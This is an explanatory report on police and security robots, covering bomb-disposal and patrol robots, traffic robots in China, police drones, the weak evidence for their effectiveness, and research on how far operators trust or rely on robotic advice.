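# Human-robot interaction in policing and security: safety, trust and human oversight

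## What do police and security robots do, and who decides what they do?

Police and security robots are machines that police forces and private security firms use in place of an officer or guard. They include tracked bomb-disposal machines, four-legged robots, drones, wheeled patrol robots and, since 2025, a small number of humanoids. Scholars disagree about what counts as a robot. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) uses a broad definition: a mechanical object that takes in information about the world, processes it and then acts on the world. This covers both a drone under a pilot's control and a machine that patrols a car park all night with nobody watching. Because the word "robot" can describe either, one has to look at the job a robot does to tell who is in charge of it.

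### Bombs, standoffs and emergency calls

Police first used robots for bomb disposal. Kelly (2025), in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*, cites the roboticist Robin Murphy as saying that police bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s and that the machines became common in the early 2000s. A technician can use a robot's camera and mechanical arm to inspect and handle a suspicious package from well away. Distance also helps when the danger is a person with a gun, and some forces use their bomb robots to talk to hostage-takers through a loudspeaker and microphone.

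Spot, a four-legged robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, has taken over part of this work. It weighs 75 pounds (34 kg), climbs stairs and opens doors, which robots on tracks or wheels do badly or not at all. According to Boston Dynamics, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for armed confrontations) in the United States and Canada were using Spot in November 2025, though this figure doesn't show how often they used it. Individual fleets are small, partly because the robot starts at about $100,000. Houston has three, the Massachusetts State Police two and Las Vegas one. Massachusetts paid about $250,000 for each of its robots, including add-ons. New York's police suspended their use of Spot in 2021 after a public backlash, then brought it back and bought two. Most of the roughly 2,000 Spots in operation worldwide belong to industrial customers.

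The teams mostly use Spot to observe. After a man crashed his car while trying to kidnap his son in St. Petersburg, Florida, in 2022, officers sent Spot to watch him and see whether he was armed. In North Andover, Massachusetts, in 2024, it helped assess a chemical waste accident at a school. The same year in Hyannis, the state police used Spot to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. They then went in with tear gas. Police rarely use a robot itself to deliver force. In the well-known American case, Dallas police killed a gunman in 2016 with explosives on a bomb-disposal robot.

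Drones do a similar job faster and from above. In a "drone as first responder" programme, police send a drone to an emergency call, often before any officer gets there, and people in a control room fly or supervise it. Chula Vista, California, began launching drones from the roof of its police headquarters in 2018. Operators steer the drone and pass on what they see, and officers on their way can watch the video on their phones. By 2023 the programme had responded to more than 16,000 calls, according to the city's figures in Isaacs and colleagues. John Ragosa, who operated Spot at Hyannis, told Kelly that in his experience a drone's battery lasts 20 to 30 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for Spot.

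### Patrol and traffic

A patrol robot is a ground robot that moves through an area by itself, records what it senses and sends alerts to people. The software usually looks for events that someone has defined in advance, such as an open window or a person in a restricted area. Some models also read licence plates. The standard example is the K5, a wheeled robot from the American firm Knightscope. Police, schools and universities have all adopted patrol robots. In 2023, the New York Police Department announced a K5 for Times Square and the subway station below it.

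Airports and border crossings suit these machines because the floors are flat and the routes are long. HTX, the science and technology agency for Singapore's police, civil defence and prison services, began testing a patrol robot called GIBSON with airport police in July 2025. The Hong Kong Police Force chose a departure hall at the Hong Kong-Zhuhai-Macao Bridge for a six-month trial of its first patrol robot, which navigates automatically and has a help button that connects people to an officer.

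Chinese police want a wider range of things flagged. 新华网's *浙江上虞公安具身智能警务场景投用* (2026) describes three systems that police in Shangyu, a district of Shaoxing, put into service on 2 September 2026. One robot tours the floors of an apartment building and looks for people loitering or following others, fights, blocked fire exits and electric bikes that residents have brought inside to charge. A two-legged robot and a robot dog patrol a night market together, and the dog carries a defibrillator. A driverless vehicle watches a tourist street, tells vendors to stop blocking the road and can reportedly force a low-flying drone to land. The district's propaganda department wrote the text, so it is best read as what the police say the equipment can do.

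Traffic duty is the newest job for these robots. In Hangzhou, 15 robots have worked at main roads and around the West Lake since 1 May 2026. They roll on four wheels, wear police caps and perform eight standard traffic-police gestures, according to 王, 郑 and 李 (2026) in *杭警智行”交管机器人亮相全国舞台 用科技的力量守护出行平安*. Their supplier, SUPCON Information, told Reuters that it had nearly 50 robots in about eight Chinese cities by August and expected to approach 200 by the end of the year (*China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*, AsiaOne, 2026). 赵 and 何 (2026) give a higher count in *交警机器人在20多个城市上岗，现场看它如何指挥交通*, with traffic-police robots in more than 20 cities that same month.

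### Levels of autonomy

A robot's level of autonomy is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting it does without a person. Isaacs and colleagues lay out a spectrum of these levels, borrowing from an earlier robotics framework. The spectrum is easiest to follow with one small job in mind, such as getting a robot down a corridor and through a closed door.

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements directly from a distance. For example, the operator steers the robot down a corridor, lines up its arm with a door handle and turns the handle. In assisted teleoperation, the operator still steers, but software helps. If she drives the robot at a wall, it stops or goes around, and once she has put the gripper near the handle, software may control the grip.

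Under supervisory control, the operator picks a destination, such as a door, and the robot makes its own way there while she watches, ready to override it or give it a new goal. What Isaacs and colleagues call executive control gives the robot the most autonomy. The operator sets only a broad goal, such as patrolling a floor until morning, and software works out the rest. Autonomous patrol is the usual case in security work, and some robots can do it without human supervision.

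These levels describe how a robot does a particular task, so the same machine can move between them in an evening. For example, a four-legged robot guarding a warehouse might patrol alone until midnight, when an alert comes in. A guard sends it to the loading bay and watches it go, then takes the controls herself to look behind a stack of pallets. The robot has operated at three levels within a few minutes. Spot is built for this kind of switching. It can run inspection rounds and look for gas leaks by itself, but police operators guide it by hand in a standoff. A brochure that calls a robot "autonomous" is therefore more useful if it specifies which tasks the robot does by itself.

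A robot's level of autonomy matters for safety, at least as a first approximation, because it determines what the person is doing when something goes wrong. A teleoperator already has her hands on the controls, but a supervisor has to notice the problem first. Some scholars still doubt that the level of autonomy should matter much to regulators, or that autonomy is the right concept at all.

### Three machines compared

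It helps to split "who decides?" into smaller questions and put them to real machines.

| Robot and task | Who steers? | Who interprets the scene? | Who acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot in a standoff | An officer with a tablet, with help from onboard navigation | Officers watching live video | Officers, through the robot or in person |
| K5 on patrol | Software, within an area that people chose | Software flags set events; a person works out what they mean | The guard or officer who responds |
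| Hangzhou traffic robot | Software, between preset positions | Software, for a set list of violations | The robot warns; enforcement stays with police |

A few people standing near each other decide what Spot does. At Hyannis, Ragosa drove the robot from a tablet that resembles a video game controller, and colleagues could follow the same pictures on a larger screen. The robot itself mostly kept its balance and tracked its location.

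The K5's software and a human guard share the work. The software can detect that someone is in a restricted area, but a person has to find out whether it is a burglar or a cleaner who has lost her badge. A person also has to go and deal with them, since the K5 has no arms. But the guard only judges what the software has flagged, so if it misses an intruder, the guard receives no alert.

In Hangzhou, the robot's cameras and radar pick up a rider without a helmet, its software classifies this as a violation, and the robot gives a spoken warning. 王 and colleagues describe a demonstration in Beijing in July 2026 in which a presenter pretended to cross on red. The robot made the stop gesture, addressed him as the comrade in grey clothes and asked him not to run the light, then gave a thumbs-up when he stepped back. On the street, the robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control, a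 SUPCON manager told AsiaOne, while police can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform.

The traffic robot decides less than it appears to. It waves traffic through in time with the traffic lights, which still determine who may go. Software decides whom to reprimand, but people chose in advance which violations to include, where the robots stand and what they say. People made many of the important choices about the traffic robot months earlier in an office, whereas an officer using Spot makes them during the incident.

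### In the loop and on the loop

A person is *in the loop* if the machine needs their approval before it takes an action, and *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. If nobody is watching, the person is *out of the loop*, at least until an alert comes in.

An officer steering Spot is in the loop for almost everything it does. A guard with a K5 is on the loop, or out of it, while the robot drives around, and in the loop for the response to an alert. Police are on the loop at best for the Hangzhou warnings. SUPCON claims that the 15 robots gave more than 170,000 warnings between May and August, a figure Reuters could not verify. If the robots worked eleven hours every day, that is over two warnings a minute across the squad, and an officer who had to approve each one would have no time for other work. A supervisor could not object to a warning before it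 was over, but she can change what the robot does next.

Buyers want roughly this arrangement because a robot that needs its own full-time operator frees up nobody. Shangyu's police chief told 新华网 that the next step there is to explore having robots do the sensing out front while people sit in a "cockpit" behind them. Describing a person in that seat as "on the loop" does not establish whether they have the time, information and authority to control anything.

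### Bantian and Singapore

The most ambitious deployment of this kind is probably the robot police station in Bantian, a neighbourhood in the Longgang district of Shenzhen. The station was already operating in July 2026, according to 解 and 全 (2026), *坂田机器人警务站正式投用 智能警务装备列装，与真人警力高效协同*. English-language coverage appeared in September, some of it, like the account in NDTV Profit, drawing on social media posts from that month. The station's equipment includes humanoids, wheeled patrol robots, four-legged robots, drones and driverless patrol vehicles, plus smart glasses and smart police cars for the human officers. Its tasks include automatic patrol, spotting "abnormal behaviour", finding missing people and responding to emergencies. Drones fly set routes while the ground robots patrol. Commanders inside the station watch the video on a large screen, give orders and send out officers or machines.

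This is probably supervisory control for the drones and wheeled robots, but the humanoids are harder to classify. 解 and 全 do not say how much of the walking and watching the humanoids do by themselves, who checks a flag for abnormal behaviour before an officer acts on it, or how many machines each commander watches, so readers can learn little from the equipment list about who decides what in Bantian.

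Shenzhen worked up to the station gradually. EyeShenzhen's *Robot joins police for routine patrol* (2025) describes a 1.38-metre humanoid called PM01 walking beside an officer outside a shopping mall in February 2025. On 6 March 2026, a traffic robot started work at a junction in Bantian. It blows a warning whistle at violations, and the local government has suggested later using it at alcohol checkpoints and accident scenes, according to Xinhua's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen*. On 30 April, the T800, a 75-kilogram humanoid that can run and do spinning kicks, joined special police on a street patrol, according to 广州日报's *Shenzhen's upgraded humanoid patrol robot hits the streets* (2026). In November, as the city prepared for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, People's Daily Online's *Robots serve, patrol streets in S China's Shenzhen* (2026) showed robots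 still patrolling the streets, as well as cleaning and serving food.

Singapore is moving more slowly. On 30 September 2026 it opened a centre for public-safety humanoids, with about S$100 million committed and mock-ups of a prison cell, a blast site and part of a chemical plant. Singapore aims to have a first humanoid doing defined tasks beside officers in a real operation by 2028, the minister Edwin Tong said at the launch, which was covered in CNA's *Blast investigations, prison cell searches*. The prototypes shown were for handling hazardous materials, investigating blast sites, searching cells and restocking ambulances. Tong, quoted in The Straits Times' *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*, assigned routine, heavy or dangerous work to robots and left judgement and empathy to officers.

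The schedule has slipped since May 2025, when the target was mid-2027, with human operators controlling the robots remotely at first and autonomous deployment from 2029 (Sun, 2025, *Home Team Humanoid Robots to be Deployed by Mid-2027*). The operator of one prototype from that period wears an exo-suit and sees through the robot's cameras with a virtual reality headset, while the robot copies his movements in real time, according to the Singaporean news site Stomp. The blast-site humanoid on display in 2026 also works by remote control. If remote control still comes first, the first humanoid to join Singapore's police in 2028 may have more in common with a 1980s bomb robot than with a K5, because a person will control its movements from a distance.

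## Have the deployed robots done what they were bought for?

Drones reach emergency calls before officers, and an outside researcher has measured by how much. There is no comparable evidence that patrol robots reduce crime, and most of the pilots that journalists have traced have ended. The only results for traffic robots come from the manufacturer and the police who use them. Almost nobody publishes results for robots used in bomb disposal and standoffs.

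### Patrol robots

The best public count of patrol robot deployments in the United States appears in *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, published jointly by 404 Media and Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom. Proof News reporters contacted contract holders and searched news articles, and found at least 21 deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Knightscope, which makes the K5, had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

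The count probably misses many deployments, because reporters hear about robots in parks and subway stations more easily than about robots in private warehouses, so it doesn't establish a failure rate of 62%. In 2026 Knightscope announced about $3.8 million in new and recurring contracts across eight sectors, although some of that money may pay for software or human guards. Contracts also end for different reasons, as four of the pilots show.

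The most expensive disappointment was in Dublin, Ohio, where a K5 called DubBot began patrolling a city parking garage in July 2025. The city retired it on 12 May 2026. Fox News reports that Dublin spent $128,080 in the first year and expected about $60,500 back, for a final cost of $67,548. The city originally planned to pay $238,440 for two robots over two years, but the second, meant for a park, never entered service. DubBot's patrols led to no arrests, tickets or criminal cases, and a city spokeswoman said it hadn't fully met operational needs.

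San Antonio's airport tested a K5 for a month in 2024 and then turned down a $21,000 one-year lease. The robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way around. A spokesperson told Proof News that it didn't respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded.

The Times Square robot patrolled the subway station overnight until its pilot expired in 2024. City leaders did not answer Proof News's questions about why they did not keep it. Officers reportedly had to accompany the robot, which couldn't use stairs. A $21,000 lease is about half of what an American security guard earns in a year, but the saving disappears if a police officer has to go with the robot.

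Salem, Oregon, ran three Daxbot robots in a downtown parking garage for three months. The pilot ended in April 2026, which the city attributed to a lack of further funding. A police sergeant said complaints about the garage were "drastically down" after the robots left. He couldn't tell whether the cause was a lingering effect of the patrols or new traffic-calming devices.

Dublin's zero arrests are also hard to interpret, because the robot could have produced that result by deterring every thief or by noticing nothing. The city can't tell which happened, since it had also installed gate arms and mirrors at the garage and collected no other performance measures. Knightscope has bought a company that supplies human guards and now sells its robots and the guards together.

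### The 46% claim

The best-known success story for patrol robots comes from Huntington Park, California, where police put a K5 in the city's largest park in June 2019. Crime reports then fell by 46%. That figure appears in Nunez's *Can robots help keep us safe?*, an article on National Geographic's website that Knightscope paid for. The trade publication Government Fleet also published the police figures, but mislabeled a rise in arrests as a reduction.

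Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) reproduces the police analysis, which compares June to December 2018, when there was no robot, with the same months of 2019. Crime or incident reports fell from 48 to 26 and citations from 120 to 38, while arrests rose from 11 to 14.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the fall in crime reports. If incidents occur independently, two periods with the same underlying crime rate would differ this much only about 1–2% of the time. The estimate is very rough, since the data are consistent with a true fall of about 13% to 66%. The change in arrests is small enough to be due to chance.

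A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the robot's effect from everything else that changed between the two years. Officers write the citations, so the 68% drop could mean that visitors behaved better or that officers spent less time in the park. If officers were there less, they would also have come across fewer crimes to report. Total police activity fell by only 10%, from 277 entries to 249. If each report, arrest and citation is a separate entry, all other activity rose from 98 entries to 171. Some of that increase may come from people pressing the robot's help button.

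Crime at any one place also varies from year to year, and an unusually bad year is usually followed by a better one, whatever the city does in response. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It may have happened here, because the police deployed the robot after residents had raised concerns about safety in the park. If the park usually had 37 reports a year, for example, a return to that figure after a bad 2018 would account for half of the drop.

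A robot may also displace crime instead of preventing it. A thief who sees one in the park may break into cars two streets away, so the park's figures improve but the city is no safer. Police can only check for this by also counting incidents in the surrounding streets.

A comparison area without a robot would help with most of this. The City of Hayward, California, reported that vehicle theft fell by 44% in 2025 and noted that thefts were also falling across the state and the country. If Hayward had put a robot in a car park that January, it could have credited the robot with a success almost as large as Huntington Park's.

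### Why one garage is not enough

Even a fair comparison needs enough incidents. Suppose a city counts incidents for equal periods before and after the robot arrives. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% fall in crime (the study's *power*) and accepts a 5% chance of a false positive if the robot has no effect.

Call the expected number of incidents in the first period N, so that the second period should have 0.8N. If incidents are independent, the variance of each count equals its average, and the standard error of the difference is the square root of N + 0.8N. To meet both targets, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% power. So:

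0.2N = 2.8 × √(1.8N), which gives N ≈ 350

A garage with 40 incidents a year would need almost nine years to record 350, and the robot would then have to patrol for another nine. With 48 reports, Huntington Park could not have reliably detected a fall much smaller than about half.

Adding a comparison site of the same size raises the requirement to about 670 incidents at each site in the first period, because the comparison site's count also varies by chance. Crimes also come in clusters, as when one thief breaks into ten cars in a night, which raises the number further. A city could roughly meet the requirement by pooling 17 garages with robots and 17 without, if each had about 40 incidents a year and was tracked for one year before the robots arrived and one year after. Dublin's single garage could not have shown whether DubBot reduced crime by a fifth.

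### Traffic robots

SUPCON says its 15 robots in Hangzhou helped reduce monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40%. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, said it could not verify the figures and that the city's traffic police did not respond to a request for comment.

By September, the police credited the robots with discouraging more than 230,000 violations and cutting the pressure on officers at major junctions by 30% to 50% at peak hours (LaPresse, 2026). It is unclear how they measured pressure. If pressure means officer-hours, the reduction would be the most useful figure published about these robots, because the pilot is meant to relieve officers of repetitive work.

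The count of violations mostly measures how busy the robots are. A rider who puts on a helmet for one junction and takes it off at the next adds one to the total. SUPCON claims that its robots recognise violations with over 95% accuracy. If this means that at least 95% of warnings are correct, up to 8,500 of the first 170,000 went to people who had done nothing wrong.

The 40% fall would be real evidence if it held up, but the published claim has no baseline period and no comparison with junctions that lack robots. The earlier robots could watch only one direction at a junction, while the upgraded ones can turn to follow the traffic. If the count comes from the robots, an upgrade would change it even if riders behaved as before. Fixed cameras at junctions with and without robots would settle this fairly cheaply.

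### Drones

The evidence is strongest for drones, partly because arrival times are easy to record. Chula Vista Police Department (2026) says its drones had flown more than 25,000 missions by 8 May 2026 and were first on the scene 17,170 times. Their average response time was 97 seconds, but this only covers calls where the drone arrived before officers, so it excludes many of the slow trips. For emergency calls in general, Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) gives an average of four to five minutes for the city's drones and six to nine for its officers. For the most urgent calls of 2024, Government Technology gives about three and a half minutes for drones and nearly eight for officers. These figures may not all be timed from the same moment. Drones arrive minutes sooner than officers in both comparisons, but a typical caller should expect to wait longer than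 97 seconds for one.

Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist who spent 20 years as a police officer, ran what his university calls the first randomised trial of drones as first responders, with police in Montgomery County, Maryland. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* covers 652 drone deployments over the five months to April 2026. The median drone arrived 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol officers. When police sent both, the drone arrived first nearly 74% of the time.

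This is good evidence that drones are fast. It is weaker evidence of their effect on the police service as a whole, because the university's summary compares drones with patrol cars rather than comparing calls randomly assigned a drone with calls that weren't. Response times also improved on calls without drones, which Mourtgos takes as a sign that the drones reduced officers' workload. That is plausible, but a quiet winter or a few new recruits would produce the same pattern.

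A drone's fast arrival helps only if it changes what happens next. Brandon Henderson, a defence lawyer quoted in Fernández's *Called 911?*, points out that a drone can't arrest anyone or treat a patient. It can, however, show police and paramedics what to expect before they arrive. In 2019, callers in Chula Vista reported a man waving a gun, and the drone's operator saw him light a cigarette with it before officers reached him. Nobody knows how often drones prevent shootings this way, and departments publicise the cases where one may have.

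Saved trips are easier to count. In Montgomery County, pilots decided that 19.5% of deployments needed no officer in person. Police departments report similar shares:

- 21% in Cincinnati, according to Police1's *The hidden return on DFR*, which covers a conference session that the drone maker Skydio sponsored
- about 20% of the first 275 calls in Fresno, according to Fenley, in *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit*
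- 18% in Minnetonka, Minnesota, where the programme costs about $260,000 a year, according to CBS News' *Several Twin Cities police departments considering the use of drones*

The share is higher in Schenectady, New York. *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026), an article by the city's drone supplier, Brinc, reports 497 calls that needed no ground unit out of 1,529 flights, or about a third. A fifth seems a fair guess for a new programme, because an outside researcher and three departments all reported figures close to that.

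These savings include many calls where an officer would have found nothing, such as a collision whose drivers have already left, and they leave out the time spent flying the drone. Cincinnati moved officers from patrol to fly its drones, and Montgomery County's rules required a pilot on a rooftop to keep the aircraft in sight. A department that saves 100 half-hour trips but uses 200 hours of pilot time has a net loss of 150 hours, though the video may justify it.

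The share of dispatches avoided can also change as a programme ages. Chula Vista Police Department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020) reported 589 avoided dispatches in about 2,500 calls, or 24%. Totals from the City of Chula Vista, apparently from around the 20,000th mission in July 2024, show 4,336, or 22%. Over the next 5,000 or so missions, the drones avoided only 293 more, or 6%. Meanwhile, the share of missions in which a drone played a role in an arrest rose from 14% to about 26%. Perhaps the department now sends drones to more serious calls, where an officer has to go anyway. It may also have changed how it records them.

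It is much less clear whether drones help to solve crimes. Berkeley's police oversight board asked a law centre at the University of California for an independent review of a proposed drone programme. In the resulting review, *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations*, Maftah (2026) found no good support for claims about staffing, safety and de-escalation, and advised against buying the drones. She also compared clearance rates (roughly, the share of crimes that police solve) in San Francisco before and after drones arrived. The yearly improvement in clearance rates increased by 0.6 percentage points for crimes where police often used drones, and by 5.9 points for crimes where they seldom did.

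Nearly all of the drone group's apparent disadvantage comes from arson, where the comparison group's clearance rate rose from 9.2% to 27.1% in a year. Without arson, the comparison group's rate fell by 0.9 points and the drone group looks better. Maftah points out the arson problem herself and calls the comparison descriptive. The comparison gives no reason to believe that drones either help or hinder police in clearing crimes.

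### Bomb disposal and standoffs

The oldest police robots have the least outcome data. The public record is mostly adoption figures, such as the count of at least 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams using Spot, and accounts of single incidents like the one at Hyannis. Neither shows how many injuries the robots prevented.

The lack of trial evidence may not matter much for bomb disposal. A technician who stands 100 metres away while a robot opens a suspicious package is safer, and it doesn't take a randomised trial to show that. A single squad also encounters too few bombs to compare injury rates with and without robots.

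Standoffs are harder to judge because the robot affects what people do. Police who use a robot to see inside a house may wait longer and avoid a shooting, or they may go in sooner because they feel better informed. The person inside may talk to the robot or panic at it. Police could learn something about these effects by pooling many teams' records of how long each standoff lasted, what force was used and what injuries there were on all sides, including standoffs where the team had a robot but didn't use it.

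### What to measure before a pilot starts

A police department should decide what would count as success before the robot arrives, because otherwise it can present almost any result as a success. Huntington Park's police counted fewer crime reports and more arrests as good news, but a department could just as easily present fewer arrests that way. *Drone as First Responder*, a guide from CJTTEC, the US Justice Department's centre for testing police technology, tells agencies to define their measures and start recording them at launch. Maftah goes further and wants the city council to set binding thresholds in an ordinance before a pilot begins.

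The San Francisco Police Department came fairly close to this with a drone trial planned for the summer of 2026. Coles (2026) publicly registered the design in advance in *Trial Phoenix*. For each eligible low-priority call in one district, the drone pilot flips a coin to decide whether to send a drone. The researchers compare waiting times, the time to clear calls and how the calls ended, with a second district as a further control. At around 2,500 calls a month, the trial can detect differences that a study of a single garage could not.

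The trial's registration gives no minimum detectable effect, and the lead investigator works for the department. A pilot who wants to take a call can also flip the coin again, so it would be safer to let the dispatch software make the random choice. Despite these flaws, the trial is a much better test than Nashville's. There, Skydio lent the police three drones to fly for 30 to 45 days, and the police planned to compile the results themselves. Their announcement, in The Tennessee Tribune's *Nashville PD to launch a “Drone as First Responder” trial program*, already described such programmes as proven.

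The right measure depends on the task:

| Task | Main outcome | Compare with | Also record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Incidents from public reports and fixed cameras | Similar sites without a robot, plus nearby streets | False alerts, missed incidents, staff hours spent on the robot |
| Traffic | Violations and injuries, from fixed cameras and hospital data | Similar junctions without a robot | Wrong warnings, officer hours at the junction |
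| Drone response | Time until police resolve the call; officer hours saved | Eligible calls that randomly get no drone | Pilot hours, repeat calls, force used |
| Bombs and standoffs | Minutes that officers spend within range of the danger | Similar incidents without a robot | Injuries on all sides, length of incident, robot failures |

The patrol row leaves out the robot's own detections because a new camera picks up incidents that nobody used to record, so a garage can look more dangerous even if the robot is making it safer. The robot's alerts belong in a separate count, along with what guards found when they checked them.

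A small city with one garage can still run a useful pilot if it limits what it tries to find out. In a few months, it can learn how often the robot breaks down, how many of its alerts are real, how many people press the help button and how many hours staff spend looking after it. It could also plant test incidents, such as a propped-open door, and count how many the robot catches. Dublin would have learned something useful from its $67,548 DubBot pilot if it had written down in July 2025 that it would keep the robot only if it caught, say, eight out of ten open doors and saved more staff hours than it used.

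## Do operators rely on their robots too much or too little?

Operators sometimes rely on their robots too much and sometimes too little. People tend to accept a robot's advice too readily when a judgement is hard and they can't find out whether the advice was right. They start to ignore a robot's alerts, including the true ones, when most of the alerts turn out to be false. Most of the evidence comes from studies of students, online volunteers and military cadets, and from general laboratory work on alarms. Only a little comes from police officers.

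### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, such as a machine, will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. A guard who thinks her patrol robot would spot an intruder trusts it, and if she skips her own round because it has sent no alerts, she also relies on it.

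In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished *misuse*, which is relying on automation too much, from *disuse*, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

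Misuse often takes the form of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequately checking other evidence. A guard may act on a wrong alert, or do nothing about an open door because the robot didn't flag it.

An operator needs *calibrated* trust, which matches what the machine can do, to avoid both misuse and disuse. Lee and See add two finer requirements. *Resolution* is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's ability changes, and *specificity* is whether that trust attaches to particular functions and times. For example, a patrol robot might detect open doors reliably but mistake shadows for people after dark. A guard with moderate trust in the robot as a whole could be about right on average but still trust it too little when it reports an open door and too much when it reports a person at night.

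An officer can follow a robot's advice exactly as often as it is right and still make bad decisions. Suppose a robot's yes-or-no advice is right 80% of the time, and an officer follows it 80% of the time. If she picks at random which advice to follow, she is right in only 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), whereas she would have been right in 80% if she had always followed it. Her own judgement helps only if the advice she rejects is mostly wrong.

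### Why questionnaires can mislead

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate statements such as "the robot was dependable". Lewis, Sycara and Walker say in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that many researchers still write their own short questionnaires, although a few validated scales exist.

Researchers have to measure reliance from what people do, such as how often they take a robot's advice or take over the controls. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) describes models that estimate a supervisor's trust partly from how often she intervenes. But a supervisor should intervene often if the robot is bad, so researchers also need to record whether the robot was right each time. They can then measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people follow, and underreliance as the share of right advice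 that they reject.

People's scores on trust questionnaires can fail to predict whether they will rely on a robot too much or too little. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and made odd requests, some of which meant damaging property or leaking information. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy but were just as willing to do what it asked.

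Lee and See suggest that an operator may trust a machine but not use it, because she has no time to switch it on or finds that it takes more effort than it saves. Her confidence in her own ability also matters. In some early experiments that Lewis and colleagues review, people used automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and otherwise worked by hand. Later work with a higher level of automation did not produce the same result. Still, an officer who doubts a robot's judgement might follow it because she has even less confidence in her own view through a blurry camera.

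### What Alabama officers thought of one robot

The study of officers that came closest to robot work used only questionnaires. In *Analyzing Human-Robot Trust in Police Work Using a Teleoperated Communicative Robot* (2021), Bordbar, Salehzadeh and colleagues recruited 54 sworn officers from four agencies in Alabama. The officers took a short communication course, then learned to drive a small robot with an Xbox controller and talk to people through its screen, microphone and speakers. The researchers could use answers from only 37 officers, partly because some of the others had left out the number that linked their before and after answers.

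The 37 officers gave the robot an average trust score of 5.43 out of 7, well above the neutral 4. Their negative attitudes towards the social influence of robots fell from 4.11 to 3.78, a change just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). There was no comparison group, so an enjoyable day of training might have had the same effect. Battery life was very important to 67% of the officers, while 43% said a humanoid appearance was not important.

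It is unclear whether a score of 5.43 is too high, too low or about right, because the researchers did not vary the robot's reliability or record what officers did when it failed. The robot also gave no advice for officers to accept or reject, though an officer driving it could still trust its radio link too much.

### When the robot disagrees

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured reliance directly, in a task framed as drone warfare. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each marking the place as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

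Everyone did this 12 times. The robot introduced itself by saying that it could process such images but might make mistakes. In fact, it did not process them and agreed or disagreed at random.

The first experiment used 135 undergraduates and the second 423 people online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their first answers had been right 72.1% and 65.0% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% and 41.3% after a disagreement. The robot agreed in half of the trials, and people almost never changed their answers in those, so the loss over the whole task was about half as large, roughly 9 and 12 percentage points.

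The robot's appearance had little effect on whether participants changed their answers. A life-size humanoid in the room had about the same influence as a projection of it on a screen. In the online experiment, a talking humanoid changed people's minds in 67.9% of disagreements, compared with 65.1% for a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box. Participants' confidence in their first answers mattered more. Those who changed their answers had been about 49% sure of them, compared with about 66% for those who didn't. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

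Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong propensity to overtrust unreliable AI. Random advice deserves no weight, so giving it any is overtrust by definition, but the participants weren't being foolish, because nobody told them whether any answer was right. A person who is 55% sure of her answer and believes the robot is right 70% of the time should switch when it disagrees, because her own answer then has only about a 34% chance of being right.

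Students also couldn't easily have discovered that the robot was guessing. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with a typical student in about eight of the 12 trials, assuming their mistakes were unrelated. The random robot agreed in six. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much people trust a robot at the start than of how they react once it has proved unreliable.

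Like these participants, police often don't learn whether their decisions were right. An officer who lets a man walk past because a robot didn't flag him seldom finds out whether he was carrying a weapon. The task is otherwise a poor match for police work, because an officer in a standoff can often wait, move the robot to get a better angle or ask a colleague. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they call for tests with police and soldiers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so the figure in a police control room would probably differ from 58%.

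### Cadets

People with relevant training may be better at judging how much to trust an algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's.

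West Point teaches its cadets about AI and high-stakes decisions, which could explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and people who choose a military academy probably differ from the public before they take any classes.

Kahn and colleagues also warn about trusting machines too little. In their account, the combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

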